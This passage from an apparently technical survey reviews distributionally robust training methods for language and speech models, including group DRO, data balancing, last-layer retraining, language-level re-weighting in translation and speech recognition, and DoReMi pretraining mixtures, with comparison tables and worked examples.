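WILDS probably overstates how often a change of domain harms performance, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that lowered it substantially. They also tested shifts across product categories and over time in Amazon reviews, and across users and over time in Yelp reviews. Many of these caused only modest drops, which leaves little room for a robust method to improve performance.

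### Balancing classes and groups

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with four simple schemes:

- Class subsampling randomly discards training examples until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- Group subsampling does the same for groups.
- Class re-weighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each batch contains equal numbers from every class on average.
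- Group re-weighting does the same for groups.

They also ran ERM and Just Train Twice (JTT), and tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs per combination. The text classifier was BERT. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and the mean is over MultiNLI, CivilComments and two image datasets. The last column gives the mean when the settings and stopping point are chosen by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

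| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean of four datasets | Mean, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class subsampling | No | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Class re-weighting | No | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group re-weighting | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
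| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

On CivilComments, both kinds of group balancing did as well as group DRO, and class re-weighting matched JTT while using half as much computation. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points.

The makeup of the two datasets partly explains this. MultiNLI already has equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, so balancing the classes changes nothing. Group subsampling cuts each of its six groups to 1,521 examples, which discards 96% of the training data. On CivilComments, where Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used four coarse groups, it discards 81%.

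Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that a classifier therefore has to learn other features, and that forcibly removing this mild shortcut does more harm than good. They suggest that group DRO can apply a gentler correction because it adjusts its weights as the losses change.

Balancing assumes that all groups are equally common in the test data, so it gives only a loose guarantee for other mixtures. If the average loss over six equally weighted groups is 0.1, the worst group could have a loss of 0.6. The group schemes need the same labels as group DRO but have one fewer setting to tune. Subsampling takes about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for both ERM and group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did not report average accuracy. In the WILDS experiments, label balancing lowered it by 2.4 points on CivilComments and 3.3 on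 Amazon.

### When re-weighting ends at the ERM solution

Zhai and colleagues' theory, introduced in the discussion of group DRO, helps explain why such different methods often give similar results. It covers any training procedure that weights each example at each step and then lowers the weighted loss, including ERM, fixed group weights, CVaR and group DRO. Under the theory's conditions, all these procedures end at the same model once they fit every training example.

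Zhai and colleagues trained a 784-parameter model on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 made no difference. At a strength of 10, the three solutions differed, but the models no longer fitted the training data.

Training a linear classifier with log loss moves its boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest examples of each class. Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2 for three harmless comments and 6 for one toxic comment. The boundary ends up at 4, halfway between 2 and 6. Counting the toxic comment three times does not move the boundary, because the nearest examples are still at 2 and 6. Deleting the harmless comments at 1 and 2 moves it to 3.

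Subsampling can therefore change the final classifier where re-weighting cannot. Consistent with this, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that without early stopping or a strong penalty, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group re-weighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

The theory does not cover early stopping, which is how group DRO achieves its lead on MultiNLI, or ordinary language modelling. If one review contains "the soup was cold" and another contains "the soup was lovely", no model can give both final words a probability of 1, so the training loss cannot reach zero and the weights still matter.

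Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, because it did not make robust methods beat ERM in realistic benchmarks such as WILDS. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because group DRO did beat ERM on CivilComments, and the other WILDS datasets involve unseen domains, where group DRO could fail for reasons unrelated to re-weighting.

They suggest three changes. A developer can add training data or start from a better pretrained model, since the final solution depends on both. A developer can also change the classifier's objective to give small groups a wider margin, meaning more distance between their examples and the boundary. The third change is to replace log loss with a loss that falls more slowly for confident correct answers, which lets the weights influence the final boundary.

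### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran a much larger comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They divide subpopulation shift into four types, which can occur together:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute is rare in training, such as mentions of a particular religion.
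- **Class imbalance:** some label is rare in training, such as "toxic".
- **Attribute generalisation:** an attribute in the test data never occurs in training.

This classification treats MultiNLI mainly as attribute imbalance, because negation words are rare, and CivilComments as a mix of attribute and class imbalance. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, attribute generalisation falls outside any uncertainty set made of training groups.

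They tested each method with group labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. When the training data had no group labels, methods that need groups used the classes instead. For every method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one three times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | MultiNLI, labels in both | MultiNLI, validation only | MultiNLI, neither | CivilComments, labels in both | CivilComments, validation only | CivilComments, neither |
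|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.8 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO | 76.0 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| CVaR | 63.0 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| Re-sampling | 72.3 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 61.0 |
| Re-weighting | 68.8 | 67.8 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 69.9 | 59.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.5 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

ERM never uses group labels in training, so its first two results on MultiNLI come from the same method with the same information. They still differ by 2.7 points, which indicates how much noise to expect. With full labels, group DRO leads ERM by 9 points, well above that difference. Its lead over the best balancing scheme is 3.7 points, smaller than in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

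When group labels were available for validation, CVaR was 5.5 points better than ERM on CivilComments but 6.5 points worse on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy on MultiNLI was also lower, at 75.1% compared with 80.9% for ERM.

The CVaR models were also poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 32.9 points for CVaR and 7.8 for ERM on CivilComments, and 41.4 and 10.7 on MultiNLI. One likely reason is that CVaR drops examples with losses below its cut-off, so training doesn't make the model more confident on easy ones. A service that sends uncertain cases to human moderators would need to recalibrate such a model first.

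On CivilComments, group DRO's precision on the worst class, presumably "toxic", was 52.0%, compared with 57.6% for ERM, so a larger share of the comments it flagged were harmless. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across models, with higher worst-group accuracy tending to go with lower worst-class precision.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed last-layer retraining in 2022, reasoning that an ERM model may already have learned the right features but combine them badly. For example, a natural language inference network might have one feature for negation words and another for whether two sentences conflict, and its last layer might give too much weight to the first. Their method trains the whole network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

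Without group labels, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*, at 66.2%, compared with 64.5% for group DRO and 59.9% for ERM. Much of the gain came from images, including bird photographs, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. It helped little on text, and on MultiNLI it was worse than ERM.

Yang and colleagues trained the last layer and the rest of the network separately, using either ordinary or balanced data for each. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the rest of the network added 1.1 points under attribute imbalance. Neither kind of balancing helped with attributes missing from training. A classifier that has seen few sentences with negation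 may never have learned good features for them, and retraining the last layer cannot add those features.

The method assumes that the necessary features are already present. Its second stage needs balanced data, which requires group labels if the imbalance is between groups. Training a single layer takes little computation. With group labels for validation, the method lowered average accuracy from 85.4% to 81.3% on CivilComments and from 80.9% to 80.2% on MultiNLI.

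Park and colleagues instead change the features themselves, with a penalty during training that discourages the network from encoding spurious patterns.

### Choosing a model without test data

DRO's objective can be computed without knowing the test distribution, but developers usually need some knowledge of that distribution to choose the settings. They have to pick a learning rate, a stopping point and perhaps an α, and they usually do this by comparing performance on data that resembles the test set.

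Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that class re-weighting, which uses no group labels in training, had a mean worst-group accuracy of 76.2% when they chose the model with a group-labelled validation set. Group DRO, which does use group labels in training, reached 65.6% when they chose the model by average accuracy. If a developer can add group labels to only one set, training or validation, these results favour the validation set, which is also smaller.

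Yang and colleagues looked for a stopping criterion that needs no group labels, and found that worst-class accuracy worked best. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 3.2 points below that of the best possible stopping point when training stopped at the peak of worst-class accuracy, and 13.7 points below when it stopped at the peak of average accuracy. Across all their datasets and methods, they report an average loss of less than 2 points from validating without group labels.

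Losses on text are larger than this average. On CivilComments, removing group labels from validation lowered group DRO by 8.0 points and re-weighting by 10.6. One reason to expect such losses is that accuracy on the worst class is a good guide to accuracy on neglected groups only if those groups mostly share a label. A classifier could be equally accurate on toxic and harmless comments overall and still flag harmless comments about one religion far too often.

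Koh and colleagues use a validation set that is shifted from the training data. For Amazon, it contains reviewers who are in neither the training set nor the test set, so tuning favours models that work for new people. Across WILDS, tuning this way gave test results as good as or better than tuning on familiar domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on image datasets with only a few, very different domains. The approach requires knowing what kind of change to expect, since tuning on new reviewers shows little about how the model will handle legal contracts.

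Another approach is to wait until users supply text, then estimate each candidate model's accuracy from its predictions on that text, without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that do this, and they fail on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations. This is plausibly because a model that relies on a shortcut is confident even when the shortcut leads to a wrong prediction, so its confidence is a poor measure of its accuracy. The estimates ranked models reasonably well on subpopulations formed from the categories of an image dataset, where there was no strong spurious correlation.

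### Do larger pretrained models narrow the gap?

Zhai and colleagues' theory suggests that better pretraining could help, because the starting point is one of the few things that can change where training ends. Yang and colleagues found support for this in images, where worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved to larger and more varied pretraining datasets. But when they compared five Transformer encoders for text, the basic version of BERT was already competitive with the others.

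These encoders are tiny by 2026 standards, and recent work gives only indirect evidence about larger models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations between syntax and domain in language models, so researchers are still studying the problem. In the clinical study by Fodeh and colleagues described earlier, standard group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three Llama models. None of these studies tracks how worst-group accuracy changes as language models grow, so that question remains open.

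Increasing model size could also make DRO less effective. A larger model fits a small fine-tuning set more easily, and once it fits every example, re-weighting has little effect. Pretraining might then shrink the gap between groups while making DRO less useful for closing the rest.

### The case for DRO

The best evidence for DRO still comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every alternative in the comparisons by Sagawa and colleagues, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues. Park and colleagues report exactly the same MultiNLI figures as Yang and colleagues for ERM, group DRO and re-sampling, so their results should not count as a fourth confirmation.

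Defenders of DRO can also argue that balancing means guessing the group weights that DRO calculates. Equal weights suit CivilComments but not MultiNLI, and a developer cannot tell in advance whether they will suit a new dataset. Since group DRO takes about as long to train as ERM and uses the same labels as group balancing, trying both takes little extra effort.

Group DRO offers no guarantee for unseen domains, but this only partly excuses its WILDS results, because it also performed worse than ERM on reviewers and repositories seen in training. Defenders could object that, with 1,252 reviewers, the training objective follows the single worst one, while the score depends on the reviewer at the 10th percentile. CVaR applied to reviewers, with α = 0.1, would train on the worst tenth of them and match the score more closely. Koh and colleagues suggest adapting worst-group methods to large numbers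 of groups but did not test this.

Newer versions of DRO also relax the assumption that each group has the same distribution in training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds uncertainty about the distribution within each group. In one test on bird photographs, the researchers changed the mixture of species in the minority group. A rival method had been slightly ahead, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35%, while the new method's stayed high. This test used images rather than text, and the researchers still chose their settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

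These arguments apply to developers who have group labels. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, group DRO and CVaR both did worse than ERM on the worst MultiNLI group when no group labels were available.

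## Languages as groups in translation and speech recognition, 2021 onwards

Developers usually know which language each text or recording is in, so multilingual data does not need the expensive group labelling that online comments do. The amount of data also varies widely between languages. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, trained language models on web text with 55 times as much English as Yorùbá. One model often has to serve all the languages, because that costs less than running a separate model for each and helps languages with little data. Most sentences also have several correct translations, so the loss rarely reaches zero, as in ordinary language modelling, and re-weighting can continue to affect training.

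The studies that treat languages as groups use uncertainty sets of mixtures of the training languages. The DRO guarantee therefore covers changes in the proportions of those languages, but not languages absent from training.

### Translation

The usual remedy for unequal data is temperature sampling, which draws sentences from language $i$ with probability proportional to $n_i^{1/\tau}$, where $n_i$ is the number of training sentences in that language. At $\tau = 1$ every language keeps its natural share, and as $\tau$ grows the shares approach equality. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset in which German supplies 50% of the sentences and Turkish 4%. At $\tau = 5$, these shares become 31% and 18%. The developer has to tune $\tau$ for each dataset, and the formula does not account for how hard a language is or how well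 the model already handles it.

Group DRO adapts to the losses but optimises only the worst one. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO ranks the second model higher, although it is far worse on two pairs and only slightly better on the third. Zhou and colleagues therefore limited the shares to a chi-square ball around the training shares, where the radius $\rho$ bounds half the divergence. With equal training shares and $\rho = 0.1$, the third pair's share can rise from 33% to at most 54%. The first model's worst-case loss is then 0.64, compared with 1.0 for the second, so DRO ranks the first model higher.

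The ball also weakens the guarantee. At $\rho = 0.3$, which Zhou and colleagues used on the dataset with German and Turkish, Turkish can rise from 4% to at most 19% of the mixture. The uncertainty set therefore excludes the all-Turkish mixture of a person who only needs Turkish translations.

They also replaced the group DRO update, which adjusts the group weights at every training step. A program can apply those weights by multiplying each example's gradient, but this changes the effective learning rate, and Transformers are very sensitive to that. Changing the mixture of sentences in every batch avoids the problem but is awkward for software that prepares an epoch's data in advance. Their alternative, iterated best response, changes the mixture once per epoch:

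1. Find the worst-case shares for the current losses. This requires only a search for one cut-off, because a pair's worst-case share is proportional to its training share times the amount by which its loss exceeds the cut-off.
2. Build a new training set with those shares.
3. Train on it for one epoch in the ordinary way, keeping a running average of each pair's loss.
4. Return to the first step with the new averages.

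Before the first step, the program subtracts a baseline from each pair's loss, as in topic CVaR. Here the baseline is the loss of an ordinary translation model on that pair.

Zhou and colleagues used two sets of translated TED talks, each with eight languages and about 760,000 sentences. They also used about 5 million sentences in German, French, Tamil and Turkish from the WMT translation competitions. They trained separate models to translate into and out of English. The table shows the WMT results in BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Tamil had the lowest scores of the four languages.

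| Method | Into English, average | Into English, Tamil | From English, average | From English, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, natural shares | 23.99 | 15.81 | 19.87 | 9.28 |
| ERM, τ = 5 | 24.76 | 16.31 | 20.29 | 10.04 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 15.78 | 19.01 | 10.29 |
| Chi-square DRO, weights updated at every step | 24.57 | 16.07 | 19.99 | 9.87 |
| Chi-square DRO, iterated best response | 25.06 | 16.48 | 20.72 | 10.73 |

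Their method had the best average and the best Tamil score in both directions, but it beat temperature sampling by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. Part of that gain may come from the learning rate schedule, which was different for ERM. On Turkish, sampling all languages almost equally did better when translating from English (16.44 against 15.53). The other DRO variants all had lower averages than temperature sampling.

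On the first TED set, the method raised the average score from 21.46 to 22.21 when translating from English, and the lowest score, for Azerbaijani, from 7.61 to 8.49. On the second set, it made two adjustments that temperature sampling cannot. It raised Korean's share throughout training, even though Korean had the most data, because the model's losses on it stayed high. It soon lowered Hindi's share, even though Hindi had a tenth as much data, because the model learned it quickly.

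Every test language was in the training data. The method did not lower average performance, and its own calculations add almost nothing to training time. It requires training an ordinary model first to get the baselines, and the developer has to choose $\rho$ and the baseline model. A poor baseline can cancel the gain. On the TED data, a baseline model trained with nearly equal shares of each language fitted the smallest languages almost perfectly, which set an unrealistic target for them. DRO then gave them too much weight, and the average fell to 21.37, slightly below ERM.

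### Hard languages and related languages

Michel and colleagues described three ways group DRO can fail when it trains one model for many tasks. It can get stuck on a hard task on which the model can no longer improve. It does not account for how training on one task can improve another, for example between related languages. It can also swing back and forth between two conflicting tasks.

Their method, Lookahead-DRO, chooses the weights that will lead to the lowest worst-case loss after the next training step. If the program takes a small step of size $\lambda$ with weights $w_j$, the loss on language $i$ becomes approximately

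$$\ell_i - \lambda \sum_j w_j\, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j.$$

The gradient products play the same role as in the re-weighting of search-query clusters. If several sets of weights give the same worst-case loss, Lookahead-DRO picks the most even one. Suppose three languages have losses of 3, 2 and 1, and the model can no longer improve on the first. Group DRO puts all the weight on that language, so the model learns nothing. No choice of weights changes the worst loss of 3, so Lookahead-DRO gives each language a third of the weight, and the model keeps improving on the other two.

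In practice, the program adjusts the weights gradually, as in group DRO. It updates the gradient products only every 100 or 1,000 steps because computing them requires a separate gradient for each language.

Michel and colleagues trained language models on 39 languages from 12 families. Perplexities are hard to compare between languages, so they also trained a separate model for each language and measured how much higher the shared model's perplexity was.

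| Method | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average increase over separate models (%) | Worst increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358 | 1,171 |
| Shares proportional to $n_i^{0.3}$ | 24.0 | 41.2 | 131 | 214 |
| Equal shares | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128 | 198 |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143 | 287 |
| Group DRO, baselined loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127 | 169 |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126 | 192 |

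Group DRO had the lowest worst perplexity because it concentrated on the languages with the highest perplexity, but it neglected languages that are easier to predict. Subtracting a baseline gave the smallest worst increase but required training 39 extra models. Lookahead-DRO avoids training them, but it was only slightly better than giving every language an equal share. The average perplexity of every shared model was more than twice that of the separate models, so choosing among the last five methods mattered much less than deciding to share one model.

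All the test languages also appeared in the training data. Lookahead-DRO has two settings to tune, the step size $\lambda$ and the speed of the weight updates. In a separate test on images, the methods differed less as the model grew, and Michel and colleagues concluded that Lookahead-DRO mainly helps when the model is small for its tasks.

Developers may also decide against treating languages equally. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes the training of a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers tried temperature sampling and another method that gives more weight to small languages. Both helped some languages with less data but clearly hurt the largest ones, which the developers cared more about, so they kept the small languages at their original shares.

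### Speech recognition

*CTC-DRO*, by Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, identifies a problem specific to speech. Many speech recognisers train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss for recordings whose transcripts don't mark when each character occurs. For every short frame of audio, the model gives a probability to each character and to a blank. An alignment assigns one of these symbols to each frame, and is valid if merging consecutive repeated symbols and then removing the blanks gives the transcript. For the word "no" and three frames, n-n-o and n-o-o are both valid. The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all valid alignments.

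An alignment's probability is a product over all the frames, so longer recordings usually have higher losses. If nearly all the probability is on one alignment and the model gives each symbol in it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 10.5 for 100 frames and 31.6 for 300, though the model is equally good on both. Many of the Spanish recordings in the study were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight, although it was among the languages the models recognised best.

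Dividing each loss by the length of its recording or transcript did not help, because this also shrinks the influence of long recordings, which carry the most information. With one model, dividing by the transcript length raised group DRO's error on the worst language from 87% to 171%. Bartelds and colleagues knew of no reliable model of how hard a language's speech is to transcribe, so they did not subtract a baseline.

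CTC-DRO makes two changes to group DRO. First, each batch contains about 50 seconds of audio from a single language, and the program adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them. It updates the weights only after every language has appeared. Second, a language that already has a high weight gets a smaller increase:

$$q_g \;\propto\; q_g \exp\left(\frac{\eta_q L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)$$

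Here $L_g$ is the language's loss, $\eta_q$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant. If one language has a constant loss of 20 and five others have constant losses of 10, the new rule at $\alpha = 0.1$ settles at weights of 36% for the hardest language and 13% for each of the others, instead of moving all the weight to the hardest. The method is more stable but loses the DRO guarantee, because this mixture is no longer the worst case.

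Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages. Each set combined languages that earlier models recognised well, moderately and badly, and had one hour of training audio per language. For the first two sets, they also ran the tests with all the available data. The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. The table shows this rate for the worst language, then the average over all six.

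| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour per language, mean of all ten tests | 57.0 / 20.1 | 55.4 / 24.9 | 43.9 / 18.4 |
| Set with Japanese, MMS, one hour | 90.0 / 26.0 | 62.2 / 29.2 | 57.5 / 24.3 |
| Set with Khmer and Korean, XLS-R, one hour | 33.2 / 17.0 | 38.0 / 25.1 | 32.2 / 17.7 |
| Set with Cantonese, XLS-R, all data | 97.2 / 28.0 | 102.9 / 44.0 | 51.4 / 18.8 |

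CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst language in all 14 tests and the lowest average error in 13. Group DRO had a higher average error than ordinary training in every test. For MMS on the set with Japanese, removing CTC-DRO's length-matched batches raised the error on the worst language from 57.5% to 84.6%, and removing its smoothing raised it to 102.1%.

The gain varies a lot. When Bartelds and colleagues repeated two of the sets with four random seeds, CTC-DRO lowered XLS-R's error on the worst language from 76.4% to 58.6% on one set but raised it from 33.2% to 34.7% on the other. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards the DRO methods, because the researchers chose those models by their improvement on the worst language. Gains for one language can come with losses for others. On the set with Japanese, MMS's error rose from 5.4% to 10.9% for German and from 30.2% to 39.2% for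 Hebrew. The Japanese error rate of 57.5% is still too high for most uses.

All the test languages were in the fine-tuning data. The extra computation is small, since the program stores one weight per language, but the developer has to tune $\eta_q$ and $\alpha$ and choose how much audio to put in each batch.

DRO can also help a language without using languages as groups. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026), the groups are codebooks, the sets of discrete labels that a speech model learns to predict during pretraining. The method gives more weight to codebooks with higher losses. Of the five languages tested, Portuguese had the least fine-tuning data (161 hours) and gained the most.

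### Languages that are missing from training

Gao, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether DRO helps with new languages. They trained recognisers on 15 languages to transcribe speech into International Phonetic Alphabet symbols, and tested them on five others (Croatian, Polish, Spanish, Lao and Cantonese). The average error on the new languages was 60.7% for ERM and 61.4% for DRO. On the training languages, DRO was much worse, with 36.1% error against 30.6% for ERM. When trained on only three Slavic languages, DRO was also worse than ERM on Croatian, French and German. The study's DRO used unadjusted CTC losses on a mixture of read and spontaneous speech, so it may have suffered from the problem that Bartelds and colleagues later described.

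A language with no relatives in the training data is a harder test. In *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) reserved these languages, and those with only one or two relatives in the data, for testing. They built on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for a starting point from which a model can adapt to a new language after a few examples. Standard MAML minimises the average loss after adaptation over the training languages. Their minimax version minimises the worst loss, and their Neyman-Pearson version minimises the average but adds weight to any language whose loss exceeds a threshold.

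They started from multilingual BERT, which Google pretrained on 104 languages, so some test languages missing from the fine-tuning data had appeared in pretraining. The table shows results for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 14 languages. Each cell gives the average F1 score followed by the lowest.

| Method | No examples of the new language | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all languages together | 51.0 / 14.3 | 68.7 / 40.8 |
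| MAML | 51.5 / 24.1 | 69.5 / 44.9 |
| Minimax MAML | 52.5 / 16.4 | 70.3 / 45.2 |
| Neyman-Pearson MAML | 53.1 / 22.6 | 70.0 / 48.1 |

Minimax training raised the average score by about one point. Without any examples, it lowered the score on the worst test language by almost eight points, though it is meant to raise the worst score. Performance on the worst training language seems to be a poor predictor of performance on the worst new one. With 20 examples, both robust versions had higher minimum scores than MAML. On question answering in eight languages, the average gains were also small, and the minimum score rose on one measure and fell on another.

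de Lhoneux, Zhang and Søgaard (2022), in *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning*, trained models to find the grammatical links between words in 13 languages and tested them on 30 others. At each step, their program trains on the language with the highest loss with probability $\phi$, and otherwise draws a language with a probability proportional to its loss. With multilingual BERT, the share of words with the correct link and label rose from 35.2% for the best simple sampling method to 36.1% at $\phi = 1$, the pure worst case, and 36.4% at $\phi = 0$. So favouring languages with high losses helped, but always training on the worst one did not add to the gain. With XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model, the best result was 42.3%, compared with 41.9% for simple sampling.

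The gain also depended on the training languages in ways that de Lhoneux and colleagues could not predict. Their method gained 1.5 points when they trained on a set of Romance languages plus Basque, but only 0.2 when Arabic replaced Basque. It always lowered the score for Belarusian, which was the highest under simple sampling, and consistently raised the scores for Breton and Swiss German. The method needs no labels beyond the language names, and its main setting is $\phi$.

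Recent speech recognisers still do badly on languages they were not trained on. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared current models on 50 languages, including some that the models do not officially support. Models that list up to a hundred languages had average character error rates of 50% to 85% and often transcribed speech in the wrong script. One version of Google's Gemma 4 had an error rate of 2.2% on English, Spanish, French and German, but transcribed Finnish as if it were Arabic or Spanish.

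## Choosing the mixture of pretraining data, 2023 onwards

The pretraining data of a large language model combines sources such as web pages, code, patents and scientific papers, and the developer has to decide how much of each to include. For The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, the shares were set by judgement. For Google's GLaM model, they were tuned on a set of test tasks. Xie and colleagues point out that such tuning can take thousands of training runs and may produce shares that suit only those tasks.

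DoReMi (domain reweighting with minimax optimisation) uses DRO to choose each domain's share of the pretraining data, without data from any test task. Topic CVaR and its successors used DRO to produce a robust model, whereas DoReMi keeps the domain weights and discards the robust model.

### DoReMi step by step

1. Train a small reference model with ERM on the existing mixture of domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy, with group DRO. The groups are the domains, and the loss is the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss per token minus the reference model's. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.)
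3. Average the domain weights over all steps of the proxy's training. Use the averages as the domains' shares in a new dataset, and train a large model on it with ERM.

With $L_i(\theta)$ for the proxy's average loss on domain $i$ and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the objective in the second step is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \left( L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right),$$

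where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The excess loss is a descendant of the baselined loss in topic CVaR. It is high on a domain that the reference model has learned and the proxy has not.

The sampling and the weight update are those of group DRO, with a factor of $e^{\eta\lambda_i}$ for a domain whose excess loss in the batch is $\lambda_i$. The program then blends in 0.1% of an equal split, so that no weight reaches zero. Xie and colleagues set $\eta = 1$ and did little tuning. With three domains and equal starting weights, one update might look like this:

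| Domain | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 41.5% |
| Code | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 30.7% |
| Old novels | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 27.8% |

The novels have the highest loss but get the lowest weight, because the reference model's loss on them is almost as high. If this update used raw losses instead of excess losses, they would get 56%. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give web text 50.0%, code 27.5% and novels 22.5%. If the run stopped there, it would return the average of the two steps' weights, so the large model would train on 45.7% web text, 29.1% code and 25.2% novels.

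The group DRO update needs non-negative losses, so the program sets any negative per-token excess loss to zero before averaging. A domain can therefore gain weight even if the proxy is as good as the reference model on average. For example, if the excess is 0.4 on half the tokens and −0.4 on the other half, the true average is 0 but the program records 0.2.

The DRO bound does not apply to the large model, which trains with ERM on a fixed mixture. Sagawa and colleagues' result that some fixed mixture leads to the DRO solution holds only for convex losses, so the evidence for DoReMi is experimental.

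### Results on The Pile

Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion. The table shows six of the 22 domains. Log-perplexity is the average log loss.

| Domain | Default share (%) | DoReMi share (%) | Log-perplexity, default | Log-perplexity, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
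| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| GitHub (code) | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.38 |

The DoReMi mixture improved perplexity on all 22 domains, even on ArXiv, whose share of the data fell by a factor of 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples. They illustrate this with three domains that share a vocabulary of three words. The first domain always uses the same word, the second uses the words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the third uses all three equally often. A model that initially gives each word a probability of one third already fits the third domain perfectly, so examples from it can only do harm. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 39%, 61% and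 0%.

Scientific papers are far from random words, so this can only be part of the explanation. Transfer may matter more, since much of what a model learns from web pages also helps it predict scientific papers.

On five question-answering and text-completion tasks, average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. The model passed the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps, 2.6 times faster than the baseline, which took 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

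On the GLaM dataset, which has eight domains, the first run of DoReMi did only about as well as giving each domain an equal share. Xie and colleagues then ran it again with a reference model trained on the new shares. The resulting mixture matched the accuracy of the one GLaM's developers had tuned on test tasks, including tasks used in the evaluation. This is the best evidence that a worst-case objective can replace knowledge of the tasks, though the gains were smaller than on The Pile.

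DoReMi assumes that the test text is a mixture of the training domains. It needs no labels beyond the source of each document, and Xie and colleagues found no loss of average performance. The developer has to choose the reference mixture, the proxy model's size and training length, and the two constants in the update.

### Do the weights transfer?

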